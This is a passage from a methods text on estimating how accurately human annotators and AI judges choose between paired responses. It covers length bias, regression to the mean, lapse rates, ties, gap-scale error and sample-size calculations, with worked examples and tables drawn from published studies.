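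The grid below shows what a set of 10,000 pairs might look like once experts have judged it. All the numbers are invented.

| Quality gap | Longer response better (congruent) | Annotator accuracy | Shorter response better (incongruent) | Annotator accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near tie | 1,100 pairs | 71% | 900 pairs | 43% |
| Moderate | 3,200 pairs | 83% | 800 pairs | 60% |
| Wide | 3,700 pairs | 93% | 300 pairs | 80% |

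A random sample of 600 pairs would include about 18 from the bottom right cell, so the standard error of the accuracy there would be about 9 percentage points. Drawing 100 pairs from each of the six cells instead lowers it to 4 points.

However, the plain average over those 600 pairs is 72%, while accuracy on the original set is 80%, because the sample contains too many pairs from the difficult cells. The correct average weights the accuracy aₕ in each cell h by the number of pairs Nₕ that the cell has in the original set:

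overall accuracy = Σₕ Nₕaₕ / Σₕ Nₕ

The weighted figure has a standard error of about 1.7 points, compared with 1.6 for a random sample of the same size, so oversampling the rare cells makes the overall average only slightly less precise.

### Why incongruent pairs matter most

Suppose one annotator reads carefully and is right on 90% of pairs, while another always picks the longer response. On congruent pairs, where the longer response is also the better one, the second annotator scores 100% and looks more accurate. On incongruent pairs, the careful annotator still scores 90%, while the second scores 0%.

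The same holds for less extreme annotators. In the Bradley-Terry formula with a bonus b for the longer response, accuracy on congruent pairs depends on the gap plus b, and accuracy on incongruent pairs depends on the gap minus b. With both accuracies converted to logits,

gap = (congruent + incongruent) / 2

b = (congruent − incongruent) / 2

In the middle row of the grid, 83% is 1.6 logits and 60% is 0.4 logits, so the gap is 1.0 and the bonus is 0.6. Congruent pairs alone would show only that the gap and the bonus add up to 1.6, because an annotator who ignored length and saw a gap of 1.6 would also produce 83%.

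The precision of both estimates is limited by the smaller of the two cells, which is nearly always the incongruent one. Longer responses are often better because they cover more of what the user asked for. Incongruent pairs are even rarer when the quality gap is wide, since a response is often much worse because it leaves out most of the answer. In Yang and colleagues' legal comparisons, the lower-level document was longer in fewer than 1% of pairs until the researchers wrote new ones.

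### Choosing pairs by their first label

An experimenter can look for candidate incongruent pairs among those where the original annotator chose the shorter response. Treating the original label as correct would be a serious mistake, though, because the experimenter doesn't know which response is better until the experts have judged the pair.

Take 1,000 invented pairs. The longer response is better in 800 of them, and the original annotators are 85% accurate whichever response is longer.

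| | Original label favours the longer response | Original label favours the shorter response |
|---|---|---|
| Longer response is better | 680 | 120 |
| Shorter response is better | 30 | 170 |

Of the 290 pairs in the right-hand column, 120 (41%) are there by mistake, compared with 4% of the pairs in the left-hand column. If new annotators with the same 85% accuracy judged all the pairs, they would confirm 82% of the labels on the left but only 56% of those on the right. The experimenter might well conclude that people judge badly when the shorter response is better, although these annotators are equally accurate in both cases.

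This is *regression to the mean*. When researchers select cases because a noisy measurement came out unusual, some of those cases were unusual only because of the noise, so a second measurement will look more ordinary.

Expert labels solve part of the problem, since the experimenter can use them to sort the pairs again, but the sample was still drawn using the original labels. Suppose the experts are always right, and they judge all 290 pairs in the right-hand column and 290 of the 710 in the left-hand column. Without weights, the original annotators will seem 93% accurate when the shorter response is better and 70% accurate when the longer one is. This apparent strong preference for short answers comes entirely from the sampling. Counting each pair from the left-hand column 710/290 = 2.45 times brings both figures back to 85%.

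Selecting pairs by stated strength has the same effect, because an annotator may write "much better" when the difference happens to look large at that moment. In the three-day repeat test from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants kept the same preference in 68.0% of cases overall, 58.6% for "slightly better" and 73.9% for "much better".

The 95% confidence interval is roughly 41% to 74% for the slight preferences and 60% to 84% for the strong ones, and both would probably be wider if they accounted for each person supplying several judgments. The chance level is also below 50%, because participants could answer "about the same", and giving that answer the second time counts as a failure to repeat. Participants gave it in 18% of the main study's judgments, and someone who answered at random with that share of ties would repeat a preference about 41% of the time.

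The pairs weren't typical either. For each participant, an AI model picked 15 of 100 candidate pairs, choosing those where the stored personal information substantially changed the response. Ordinary pairs would probably be closer and have lower repeat rates.

Because the slight preferences were so unstable, the researchers trained and tested their reward model only on the 291 pairs labeled "much better". The model matched 72.8% of those choices. People repeated such choices 73.9% of the time, so some of the model's apparent errors are probably noise in the labels.

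### Examiners and scripts with known marks

Marked school exams provide natural pairs with a reference label and a gap scale that are independent of the comparison. *How accurate are examiners' judgments of script quality?* (Gill and Bramley, 2008) used real scripts from one History and one Physics paper, taken by students at the end of secondary school in England. Gill and Bramley removed all the marks from scanned copies and asked senior examiners which of two scripts was better. The reference label was the script with the higher original mark, and the difference in marks measured the gap.

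The design avoids several problems of earlier studies. Gill and Bramley planned in advance for 75 comparisons at each mark difference of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, and 25 at each of 12, 14 and 16. No examiner saw the same script twice, so nobody could rely on memory. Each examiner received the pairs in a different random order and had to choose a winner without re-marking the scripts.

In Physics, five examiners made 450 comparisons and matched the original marks in 77.8% of them. Accuracy rose fairly steadily with the mark difference, reaching 80% at six marks. In History, six examiners made 413 comparisons and matched the marks in 66.1%. Their accuracy was 44% at two marks and 75% at four, then fell step by step to 60% at twelve before rising to 86% at sixteen.

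With the marks removed, the History examiners were less accurate than the Physics examiners at every mark difference except four. Gill and Bramley had expected the History examiners to do better. When examiners meet to set a grade boundary, they look for the range of marks in which they can't agree whether the work deserves the grade. That range was three marks wide in History and six in Physics, which suggested that the History examiners could see finer differences.

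According to Gill and Bramley, the most likely explanation is that essay marks are less reliable than marks for short answers, so the History reference labels contain more errors. A rough calculation shows that this could account for the difference between the subjects. It assumes that examiners in both subjects choose the truly better script 80% of the time, and that their errors are independent of errors in the marks. If the marks put 97% of Physics pairs in the right order but only 77% of History pairs, accuracy against the marks will be 78% in Physics and 66% in History, almost exactly as observed.

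Some evidence counts against this. In an earlier study, Gill and Bramley had a principal examiner re-mark the scripts from one exam, and using the new marks hardly changed the share of pairs that examiners put in the right order. Unreliable marks also can't easily explain why History accuracy was lower for scripts twelve marks apart than for scripts four marks apart, since marking errors should reverse the order of close scripts more often than distant ones. Part of the fall may be chance, because the 60% comes from about 25 comparisons and has a standard error of about 10 points. Gill and Bramley also note that the History paper, with three different types of question, was harder to take in as a whole. They didn't sort the scripts by length, so the results can't show whether long essays misled the examiners.

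The examiners also rated their confidence in each choice.

| Accuracy against the marks | Not confident | Fairly confident | Very confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 48.0% | 60.5% | 74.6% |
| Physics | 69.6% | 73.0% | 87.9% |

In Physics, accuracy rose more steeply with the mark difference when examiners were very confident. For an average examiner who was very confident, Gill and Bramley's fitted model estimates accuracy at 66% for scripts two marks apart and 96% for scripts ten marks apart. For one who was not confident, it rises only from 70% to 77%. Some pairs may have been hard to compare for reasons the marks don't capture, such as two students doing well on different questions. Averaging these pairs with the rest makes the curve of accuracy against mark difference flatter than it is for the pairs on which examiners felt sure.

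### Sorting pairs by an AI judge's margin

Few preference datasets include a score for each response, but an AI judge can supply them. In *ReFigBench*, Fan, Wei and colleagues (2026) had AI agents rebuild 1,000 figures from scientific papers as editable PowerPoint slides, using ten combinations of model, software and method. GPT-5.4 scored every slide out of 100. Separately, people compared pairs of slides made from the same figure. They preferred one slide in 2,990 of their 4,270 judgments and called the rest ties.

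The table shows how often the person preferred the slide with the higher AI score. These figures measure agreement between an AI judge and a person, not the accuracy of either.

| Difference between the two AI scores | Judgments, one scoring run | Agreement | Judgments, mean of three runs | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 2 points | 306 | 46.7% | 395 | 53.2% |
| 2 to under 5 | 610 | 58.2% | 624 | 60.7% |
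| 5 to under 10 | 816 | 70.2% | 842 | 75.7% |
| 10 or more | 1,258 | 87.0% | 1,090 | 90.9% |

Agreement between people's choices and GPT-5.4's scores rises from about 50% to 87.0% as the score margin grows. GPT-5.4 scored the responses without access to those choices, so the result is less circular than it would be if the scale had been fitted to them.

Repeated scoring shows regression to the mean. When GPT-5.4 scored the same slide three times, its scores typically varied by 3 to 4 points, and the difference between two slides varied by 4 to 5, so many of the margins of 10 or more in a single run were partly luck. Averaging three runs moved 168 judgments out of that group, and agreement on the rest rose. A margin of less than 2 points is mostly noise, whether it comes from one run or the average of three.

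Fan and colleagues also report that people agreed with each other on only 59.1% of the 154 pairs that more than one person judged. They conclude that the AI judge agrees with an individual more often than a second person does. But if the 59.1% counts a tie as a third possible answer, the matching figure for the AI judge is lower, at about 51% to 53%. If it leaves out ties, the formula for two equally accurate, independent annotators gives each person an accuracy of about 71%. Even a perfect judge would then agree with people only about 71% of the time, but GPT-5.4 agreed with them 72.4% of the time. This may be because the 154 pairs were closer in quality than the rest, or because the small sample made the 59.1% several points too low.

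The AI scores and the human judgments also measured slightly different qualities. GPT-5.4 deducted points when an agent drew arrows that didn't stay attached to their boxes. People had a summary of such faults and instructions to consider them, but they mostly rewarded slides that looked right. A slide could therefore score several points higher on the AI scale without seeming any better to the person judging it.

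### Assertive wording and missed errors

In their experiment on cautious and assertive tone, Hosking and colleagues compare quick labels with careful ones. Crowd workers marked factual errors in 1,500 product descriptions, summaries and how-to guides written by five language models from 2023, and the researchers carefully labelled about 300. The table leaves out refusals.

| Requested tone | Responses with a factual error, according to crowd workers | According to the researchers |
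|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

As the tone grew more confident, the crowd workers reported fewer errors and the researchers found more. The workers' rate of reporting errors fell from more than half the researchers' rate in cautious responses to less than a tenth in assertive ones. The workers were instructed to check facts on Wikipedia or Google.

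The percentages in the researchers' column correspond to 6 errors among 48 cautious responses, 12 among 59 ordinary ones and 14 among 57 assertive ones. With so few responses, the rise from 12.5% to 24.6% could be chance. The workers' under-reporting of errors in assertive responses is much too large to be chance. But the researchers' labels aren't blinded, because the researchers knew what they were testing and almost certainly noticed the responses' tone.

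Individual workers probably noticed more errors than the table suggests. About four people judged each response, and Hosking and colleagues used the majority answer, counting an even split as half an error. If each worker independently notices an error 30% of the time, this method counts 22% of errors. That is close to the result for ordinary responses, where the crowd's error rate was 21% of the researchers' rate.

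### Recent work on existing preference sets

Published re-annotations of ordinary preference pairs that report human accuracy by length or style are hard to find, even from 2025 and 2026. Yang and colleagues tested this with human judges on 300 legal comparisons, but used documents rewritten for the purpose. The audit of HelpSteer3 grouped judgments by stated preference strength and didn't analyze length.

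A quick version could use MultiPref, the dataset that Kaufmann and colleagues used. Two experts and two crowd workers judged each pair, so the experts' shared choice could serve as the reference label for measuring the crowd workers' accuracy in each length stratum. However, leaving out pairs on which the experts disagreed would remove many near ties. Kaufmann and colleagues grouped pairs by length only to compare response times, but they did find that preferences tended to be very slightly weaker when the texts were longer.

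There is more evidence on AI judges. In *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) sorted existing pairs of answers to questions about images. GPT-4o decided, without seeing the image, which answer was more informative, meaning that it offered more explanation, facts or context. In one benchmark, people had preferred the less informative answer in 32% of pairs, usually because the more informative one contradicted the image. The accuracies below are calculated from each judge's overall accuracy and the difference between the two groups, both of which Zou and colleagues report. A judge is correct when it prefers the same answer as people did.

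| AI judge | More informative answer preferred (68% of pairs) | Less informative answer preferred (32%) | All pairs | If the two groups were equally common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 80% | 39% | 67% | 60% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 26% | 66% | 56% |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | 82% | 29% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 78% | 18% | 59% | 48% |

Changing only the mix of pairs would lower GPT-4o's accuracy by ten points. Zou and colleagues argue that the balanced figure better reflects real performance. It does make the bias easier to see, but accuracy on ordinary data depends on how often the less informative answer is better. An experimenter should therefore report accuracy for both groups and state the weights.

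These results also show why fresh labels matter. Zou and colleagues grouped the pairs by a human label that they treated as correct. In the invented example of 1,000 pairs, a judge who was always right would match 96% of the original labels that favoured the longer response but only 59% of those that favoured the shorter one. Label noise could therefore produce a 37-point difference for an unbiased judge. It can't explain the whole difference here, because a perfect judge would still do much better than 26%. But the true effect for GPT-4o may be well below the reported 59 points, and re-annotating the smaller group would show by how much.

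Human experts sometimes both rate responses and choose between them, which lets researchers compare their ratings with their choices. Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Preferred, Not Safer* with clinicians who compared answers to medical questions without knowing which models had written them. In 5,168 comparisons, clinicians rated their chosen answer less accurate than the other in only 2.1% of cases, and no more accurate in 39.0%.

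The 2.1% can't be treated as an error rate, because the same clinician made the choice and gave the ratings, and people who like a response tend to rate it well on everything. In Hosking and colleagues' study, crowd workers marked responses written for a different prompt as less factual, even though they were told to judge the facts regardless of the prompt.

Elhassan and colleagues also split the responses by length. Clinicians rated 24% of the short ones and 50% of the long ones as inaccurate. Among short responses, clinicians tended to prefer the models they rated as more accurate, with a correlation of 0.62. Among long responses, the correlation was 0.01. This could mean that mistakes are harder to notice in long responses, but long responses may also have come from harder cases. The correlations compare only about a dozen models, which didn't all answer the same questions. The split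 is also by response length, so it doesn't show what happened when the shorter of two answers was better.

### When length is part of quality

Sorting pairs by length doesn't separate length from quality, because the two usually change together. In Hosking and colleagues' study, cautious responses tended to be shorter, so they made fewer factual claims that could be wrong. Elhassan and colleagues counted clinicians' ratings of completeness and clarity as "surface" features along with length, though a patient might reasonably care whether an answer is complete and clear.

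Public leaderboards handle style with a statistical adjustment. *RSI Arena* estimates how much each of its four style counts affects people's votes, then rates the models as if their answers had the same style. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), an analysis of about 137,000 votes on Compar:IA, a leaderboard backed by the French government, found that the effects of formatting, length and language overlap considerably. It also notes that when another leaderboard introduced such an adjustment in 2024, the researchers couldn't tell whether voters were biased towards style or were responding to real quality. More votes can't settle this, but experts' reference labels can if the experts don't share the voters' habits.

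When Zou and colleagues matched answers by length, the difference between GPT-4o's two accuracies fell from 59.0 to 44.6 points, and Gemini-2.5-Flash's fell from 40.6 to 33.7. Matching therefore helps, but most of the effect came from something other than the number of words.

Congruent and incongruent pairs can also come from different kinds of prompt. If the shorter response tends to win on arithmetic questions and the longer one on requests for advice, a difference in accuracy between the two groups may reflect the subject of the prompt rather than the length of the responses. The experimenter should compare the groups within one kind of prompt and at similar quality gaps, which leaves even fewer pairs in the cells that already had few.

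When questions have known answers, sampling many responses can produce both kinds of pair for similar questions. *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation* (2026) tests AI judges on pairs that differ greatly in length, with either a long correct solution and a short wrong one or the reverse. For problems that no model had solved, it pairs a bare correct answer written by hand with a long, wrong solution from a strong model. Those pairs are constructed, and they are unusually hard for anyone who values an explanation. An answer key doesn't measure the size of the quality gap, so the benchmark's pairs can reveal a length bias but not how it changes along the accuracy curve.

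## Turning judgments into an accuracy curve

Planted errors, quality ladders and re-annotated natural pairs all produce the same kind of data. For each judgment, the experimenter knows the quality gap, the difference in length or style, and whether the annotator chose the better response. This formula turns the judgments into an accuracy curve:

P(correct) = λ/2 + (1 − λ) · σ(kΔ + βd)

The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)) is the logistic function behind the Bradley-Terry curve. The other symbols are:

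- Δ, the quality gap, on whatever scale the experimenter uses
- k, the annotator's sensitivity, or how many logits each unit of gap adds
- d, the signed difference in length or style, which is positive when the better response is the longer or more polished one and negative when the worse response is
- β, the weight the annotator gives to that difference
- λ, the lapse rate.

Lapses are right half the time, so they contribute λ/2 to accuracy, and the other judgments follow the logistic curve. *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer, 2025) uses the same mixture for human raters and estimates a separate lapse rate for each one. On unscreened raters' judgments of compressed images, its model correctly ranked the reference image first, while two other Bradley-Terry models did not.

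The simplest coding for d is +1 or −1, but the size of the difference can matter too. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), AI judges chose the longer response about as often as people did when the lengths differed by less than 25%, but 9.1 percentage points more often when one response was at least twice as long as the other. For AI judges, *OSCAR* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the logarithm of the length ratio, divided by its standard deviation.

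Take an annotator with λ = 0.1, k = 1 and β = 0.8, and a pair with a gap of 0.5.

| Longer response | kΔ + βd | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The better one (d = +1) | 1.3 | 76% |
| Neither (d = 0) | 0.5 | 61% |
| The worse one (d = −1) | −0.3 | 43% |

In the last row, the pull of length (0.8) is stronger than the pull of quality (0.5), so the annotator is usually wrong.

### Which pairs determine which parameter

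| Parameter | Pattern in the data | Most useful pairs |
|---|---|---|
| λ | Accuracy levels off at 1 − λ/2 | Very wide gaps |
| k | How fast accuracy rises with the gap when d is fixed | Moderate gaps |
| β | The difference between congruent and incongruent pairs with equal gaps | Close pairs of both kinds |

Near ties are little help in estimating k, because accuracy at a gap of zero is 50% for every k if the responses also match in style. For the annotator in the example, a gap of about 2, where accuracy is 84%, is the most useful for estimating k.

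A study with only congruent pairs can't separate k from β if length grows with quality, as it often does on a quality ladder. Suppose d is always half of Δ. Then kΔ + βd equals (k + β/2)Δ, and the data determine only the sum k + β/2. These three annotators would produce the same results on every congruent pair:

| k | β | Accuracy at Δ = 2, congruent | Accuracy at Δ = 2, incongruent |
|---|---|---|---|
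| 1.4 | 0 | 90% | 90% |
| 1.0 | 0.8 | 90% | 74% |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 90% | 41% |

(All three have a lapse rate of 0.1.)

If d is instead +1 for every pair, β raises the whole curve by a constant, so accuracy starts above 50% at a gap of zero. This reveals β only if the experimenter is sure where zero is on the scale, because a scale that understates every gap by the same amount produces an identical curve.

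AI judges that favour models from their own family create a similar problem. Liu and colleagues prove that if all the judges and all the models they compare belong to just two families, the data can't separate a family's quality from its judges' favouritism. Adding a judge from a third family solves this, because none of the models being compared belong to its family.

### Why lapses need very easy pairs

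Assuming that annotators never lapse can badly distort k. In *The psychometric function I*, Wichmann and Hill (2000) describe an observer doing six blocks of 50 trials in a visual detection task. The observer answers every trial in the easiest block correctly until the last one, then blinks, guesses and gets it wrong. With the lapse rate fixed at zero, that one mistake cuts the fitted slope from 1.045 to 0.560, because a curve that approaches 100% makes an error on a very easy trial almost impossible. When the lapse rate is allowed to vary, the fitted slope is 1.062.

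Letting the lapse rate vary helps only if the data contain information about lapses. Palamedes Toolbox's *Oh, that pesky lapse rate*, a guide to curve-fitting software, simulates 3,000 trials at five levels of difficulty, with accuracy of only about 85% at the easiest level. Curves with lapse rates from zero to 20%, in the units used here, fit those trials almost equally well. These curves have different slopes, so the slope is uncertain too.

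The guide recommends adding trials so easy that any error is almost certainly a lapse. In preference annotation, these could be pairs like Hosking and colleagues', in which one response was written for a different prompt. With 200 such pairs and a true lapse rate of 10%, annotators would make about ten errors, and the estimate of λ would have a standard error of about 3 percentage points. If there are too few easy pairs per person, a model that estimates everyone's lapse rate together can use data from the rest of the group.

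### Differences between annotators, pairs and orders

The basic formula treats all annotators as alike, and all pairs with the same Δ and d as equally hard. A fuller version relaxes both assumptions and adds the order of presentation:

P(correct) = λₐ/2 + (1 − λₐ) · σ(kₐΔ + βₐd + γₐs + uᵢ)

Parameters with the subscript a are specific to one annotator. The term uᵢ adjusts for pair i being easier or harder than is typical for its quality gap. The variable s is +1 when the better response comes first and −1 when it comes second, and γ is the annotator's bias towards the first position.

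When annotators differ in sensitivity, fitting one curve to all their choices can make it look as if they lapse when they don't. Suppose one annotator has k = 0.5, another has k = 2, and neither ever lapses. At a gap of 3, they are right 82% and nearly 100% of the time, so their average is 91%. An annotator with the average sensitivity of 1.25 would be right 98% of the time. Someone who fitted one curve to both people's choices might attribute the shortfall to inattention. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) gives each AI judge its own sensitivity because AI judges seldom act like careless or hostile workers but do differ in how well they detect small differences.

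Differences between pairs also flatten the average curve. If uᵢ has a standard deviation of 1 logit, the slope of the average curve is about 14% lower than the slope for a typical pair.

Showing each pair in both orders prevents position bias from favouring either response, but the bias still flattens the accuracy curve. For example, a judge with k = 1 might pick the first of two equally good responses 90% of the time. At a gap of 1, this judge is right 96% of the time when the better response comes first and 23% when it comes second. The average is 60%, compared with 73% for a judge with the same k and no position bias.

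Liu and colleagues show that, for close pairs, leaving out the position term reduces the fitted sensitivity to about 1 − D² times its true value. D is the share of equal pairs on which the judge picks the first response minus the share on which it picks the second. For the judge in the example, D is 0.8, so the fitted sensitivity is about 36% of the true one. They tested this on 15 AI judges, using separate prompts to estimate the position bias and the sensitivity. Including position raised the estimated sensitivity of 14 of them, and the changes closely followed the formula. Llama-4-Scout's estimate rose from 0.36 to 0.67.

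A judge can have a low slope because it is biased towards one position, even if it can tell good responses from bad ones. This bias is easy to correct for if the experimenter has recorded the order of every pair.

### Ties

Many interfaces let annotators declare a tie, so the model needs a third outcome. One option is the Rao-Kupper model, which *Tied Pools and Drawn Games* (2025) describes for sports and games. In terms of the quality gap, and leaving out lapses and style,

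P(correct) = σ(kΔ − t)

P(wrong) = σ(−kΔ − t)

and the remaining judgments are ties. A larger t means that the annotator needs a bigger perceived difference before choosing. With k = 1 and t = 0.5:

| Gap | Correct choices | Ties | Accuracy without ties | Accuracy with ties as half right | Accuracy if forced to choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38% | 24% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 62% | 20% | 77% | 72% | 73% |
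| 2 | 82% | 11% | 92% | 87% | 88% |

Dropping ties makes the curve about 20% steeper than a forced choice would, because it removes the judgments the annotator was least sure about. Counting each tie as half right gives a curve much closer to the forced-choice one. However, one value of t may not suit every comparison, and *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) lets the tendency to tie vary between pairs of chatbots.

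Researchers partly disagree about whether ties indicate small differences. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, studied human votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers. Lee defined the *margin* between two models as how far the winner's share of non-tied votes exceeds 50%. Among pairs of models with at least 200 non-tied votes, the median tie rate was 11.4% overall and 21.1% for pairs with a margin of 10 percentage points or less.

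Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, found almost no such pattern in 106,000 human votes from the same website. Ties were about as common between models with distant ratings as between models with similar ones, though slightly rarer at the widest differences. The type of question mattered more. Ties were 37% more likely on the easiest questions and 35% more likely on the most objective ones, as rated by GPT-4.1.

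Both studies measure how close two models are, not how close two responses are. A strong and a weak model may answer an easy factual question equally well, in which case a tie is the right verdict. Jenadeleh and colleagues' image study is better evidence on individual pairs, and its "not sure" answers did become rarer as the quality gap grew.

### Errors in the gap scale

Random error in the measured gaps makes the fitted curve too flat. Suppose the true differences between responses have a standard deviation of 2 logits, and the scale adds independent errors with a standard deviation of 1. The scale's reliability is then 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8. Pairs with a measured gap of 2 have an average true gap of only 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, because error makes many of them look further apart than they are. An annotator with k = 1 is right on 80% of these pairs, but would be right on 88% of pairs with a true gap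 of 2.

Some of the lost accuracy comes from close pairs that the scale puts in the wrong order, which makes their reference labels wrong. The fitted slope is also somewhat lower than the reliability suggests, about 0.7 instead of 0.8 in this example, because true gaps still vary among pairs with the same measured gap.

Errors in estimating the gaps of existing pairs do more harm than equal scatter in the true gaps of pairs built to a target, as long as those gaps average out to the target. For example, if an experimenter builds pairs to have a gap of 2, and their true gaps average 2 with a standard deviation of 0.9, accuracy falls only from 88% to 85%.

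To correct the slope, the experimenter can have two separate groups of experts measure the gaps and use the differences between their measurements to estimate the error. The experimenter can then fit a model that estimates the true gaps along with k. Collecting more annotator judgments on the same pairs won't help, because the curve will be estimated more precisely but will still be too flat. When the gaps are estimated from the same choices used to measure accuracy, this circularity can instead make the curve too steep.

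### Bins, monotone fits and fitted curves

There are three common ways to draw the curve, and they differ in how much they assume about its shape.

The simplest method is *binned estimates*, in which the experimenter groups pairs with similar gaps into bins and plots the accuracy of each bin. This assumes nothing about the shape of the curve, but each point is noisy. With 100 independent judgments at 75% accuracy, the standard error is 4.3 percentage points. Wider bins reduce the noise but hide how accuracy changes within each bin.

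A *monotone fit* assumes only that accuracy never falls as the gap grows. Suppose four bins with 100 judgments each have accuracies of 55%, 68%, 64% and 81%. The fit replaces the two middle values, which are in the wrong order, with their average of 66%. In Gill and Bramley's study, it would flatten the decline in the History examiners' accuracy between four and twelve marks. That is sensible if the decline was due to chance, but it would hide a real one. Congruent and incongruent pairs should be fitted separately, because a change in the mix of the two can make overall accuracy fall even when accuracy rises within each group.

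The *parametric curve*, the formula at the start of this section, uses all the judgments to estimate λ, k and β. The usual method is maximum likelihood, which finds the values that make the observed choices as probable as possible. The fitted curve can separate the effect of length from that of quality and predict accuracy at gaps that no pair had, though the predictions depend on the shape being right. Fitting also requires some errors, because the estimate of k would grow without limit for an annotator who never erred. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a benchmark of research ideas from language models, notes the same problem with Bradley-Terry scores when one model wins essentially every comparison.

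Plotting the binned points over the parametric curve makes a bad fit easy to see. Small datasets scatter around even a correct curve, so Wichmann and Hill recommend simulating many datasets from the fitted curve and checking whether the real data lie further from it than the simulated data usually do.

### How many judgments a curve needs

To show that annotators with a true accuracy of p do better than chance, a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power needs about

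n = (1.96 · 0.5 + 0.84 · √(p(1 − p)))² / (p − 0.5)²

independent judgments. Power is the chance that the test will detect a difference that really exists.

| True accuracy | Judgments needed to tell it from 50% |
|---|---|
| 55% | 783 |
| 60% | 194 |
| 65% | 85 |
| 75% | 29 |

When accuracy is half as far from 50%, the number of judgments needed roughly quadruples, so near ties need by far the most. Showing that accuracy *rises* with the quality gap also takes more judgments than showing that it beats chance. Distinguishing 65% accuracy at one gap from 75% at another takes about 329 judgments at each gap.

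Lee applies nearly the same calculation to whether people prefer one model to another. Lee approximates the number of judgments needed for 90% power as 2.63 divided by the square of the margin, where the margin is the preference rate's distance from 50%. If people prefer one model 55% of the time, this gives about 1,050 judgments. Of the 34 pairs of Chatbot Arena models with at least 200 votes, six had margins of 10 points or less, and a typical pair among those six needed about 500 votes. A larger share of model pairs, 41%, had margins this small in BigCodeArena, where people compare programs and can run them.

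Lee suggests estimating the margin from a pilot of 30 to 100 judgments. In Lee's example, one model wins 56% of 50 pilot judgments, which implies that 731 judgments are needed. But the 95% confidence interval for the win rate runs from about 42% to 70%. If the true rate were 70%, only 66 judgments would be needed, while a rate near 50% would require too many to collect. A pilot of this size can show that a difference is large, but it can't determine how many judgments are needed to detect a small one.

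How ties are counted also changes the number of judgments needed. For comparisons near the bottom of the range, Lee's margin was 13.3 points without ties, 10.5 when each tie counted as half a vote for each side, and 9.3 when all ties counted against the same model. Lee puts the numbers needed at 186, 300 and 385 respectively. The approximation gives lower figures of about 150, 240 and 300. By either set of figures, counting ties as half-votes takes about 60% more judgments than dropping them, and counting them all against one model takes about twice as many as dropping them.

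Part of the difference between dropping ties and splitting them into half votes is artificial. If 20% of judgments are ties, getting 100 choices after dropping ties takes 125 judgments. Splitting ties also takes 125 judgments once the calculation accounts for half votes varying less than wins and losses.

### Repeated judgments

These numbers assume independent judgments, but two people who judge the same pair may fall for the same misleading detail, and one person's judgments share that person's habits. If every pair receives m judgments, and the correlation between two judgments of the same pair is ρ, the experimenter has to multiply the required number by the *design effect*:

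1 + (m − 1)ρ

With five annotators per pair and ρ = 0.2, the design effect is 1.8, which raises the required number of judgments from 783 to about 1,410, spread over 282 pairs. If each annotator also judges 50 pairs, and two judgments by the same person have a correlation of 0.02, the design effect rises by 49 × 0.02 = 0.98 to 2.78, and the required number of judgments is about 2,180.

Even a small correlation between an annotator's judgments matters when that annotator judges most of the pairs. No matter how many pairs one person judges, the resulting estimate of accuracy for annotators in general is no more precise than one from 1/ρ independent judgments, where ρ is the correlation. When ρ is 0.02, that limit is 50 judgments.

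Lee found that accounting for shared prompts made almost no difference on Chatbot Arena, because nearly every vote on a given pair of models came from a different prompt. That check doesn't cover repeated votes by the same person, and it doesn't carry over to annotation projects where several people judge each pair. In simulations by Liu and colleagues, five judges assessed the same pair for every prompt. Treating their judgments as independent gave 95% confidence intervals that contained the true value only 83% to 84% of the time. Grouping the judgments by prompt raised this to 94% to 95%.

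Grouping didn't fix the intervals from a model that left out position, length and family bias. They contained the true value 55% of the time with 1,000 judgments and only 36% of the time with 10,000, because they narrowed around the wrong value.

When an AI judge sees a pair in both orders, *What Proves You Wrong* combines the two verdicts into one result. Counting them separately would double the apparent sample size without adding any new pairs.

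### More pairs or more annotators per pair

If new pairs are free, the best way to estimate average accuracy is to have one annotator judge each pair, because a second judgment of the same pair adds less information than a judgment of a new one. But pairs usually cost something, since someone has to plant the error or decide which response is better. The most efficient number of annotators per pair is about

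m = √( (cost of a pair / cost of a judgment) · (1 − ρ) / ρ )

Suppose an expert label costs $20, an annotator's judgment costs $2, and ρ is 0.2. The formula then gives 6.3 as the best number of annotators per pair. With $10,000, six annotators per pair would yield about 1,875 judgments of 312 pairs, equivalent to about 940 independent judgments. One annotator per pair would yield about 455. If making a pair costs no more than a judgment, the best number drops to two.

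Published advice on whether to label more items or collect more labels per item differs because the studies have different aims. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) cites a result by Dorner and Hardt that, under particular assumptions about binary comparisons, labelling more items can be better than relabelling the same ones when the budget is large. In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024), Homan, Korn and colleagues ran simulations based on human ratings of toxic and offensive posts and found that as many as 100 ratings per item could be better than fewer ratings of more items.

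Homan and colleagues assume that no item has a single right answer, and they compare models with the full spread of human opinion on each item, which takes many ratings to measure. An accuracy curve has a reference label for every pair and averages over pairs, so it usually needs more pairs rather than more ratings per pair. The best split between items and ratings per item also depends on the analysis. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026), changing how the simulation resampled the data lowered the required number of ratings per item from 100 to 40 for two measures.

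Some pairs should get several judgments each, even when one judgment per pair would be most efficient. Without repeated judgments, the experimenter can't estimate ρ or tell hard pairs from careless annotators.

### Choosing pairs as the judgments come in

An adaptive procedure chooses each new pair based on the annotator's earlier answers. In a common version, the *staircase*, two correct answers in a row narrow the gap and any wrong answer widens it. The gap settles where the annotator has a 50% chance of answering two in a row correctly, which means an accuracy of √0.5, or 70.7%.

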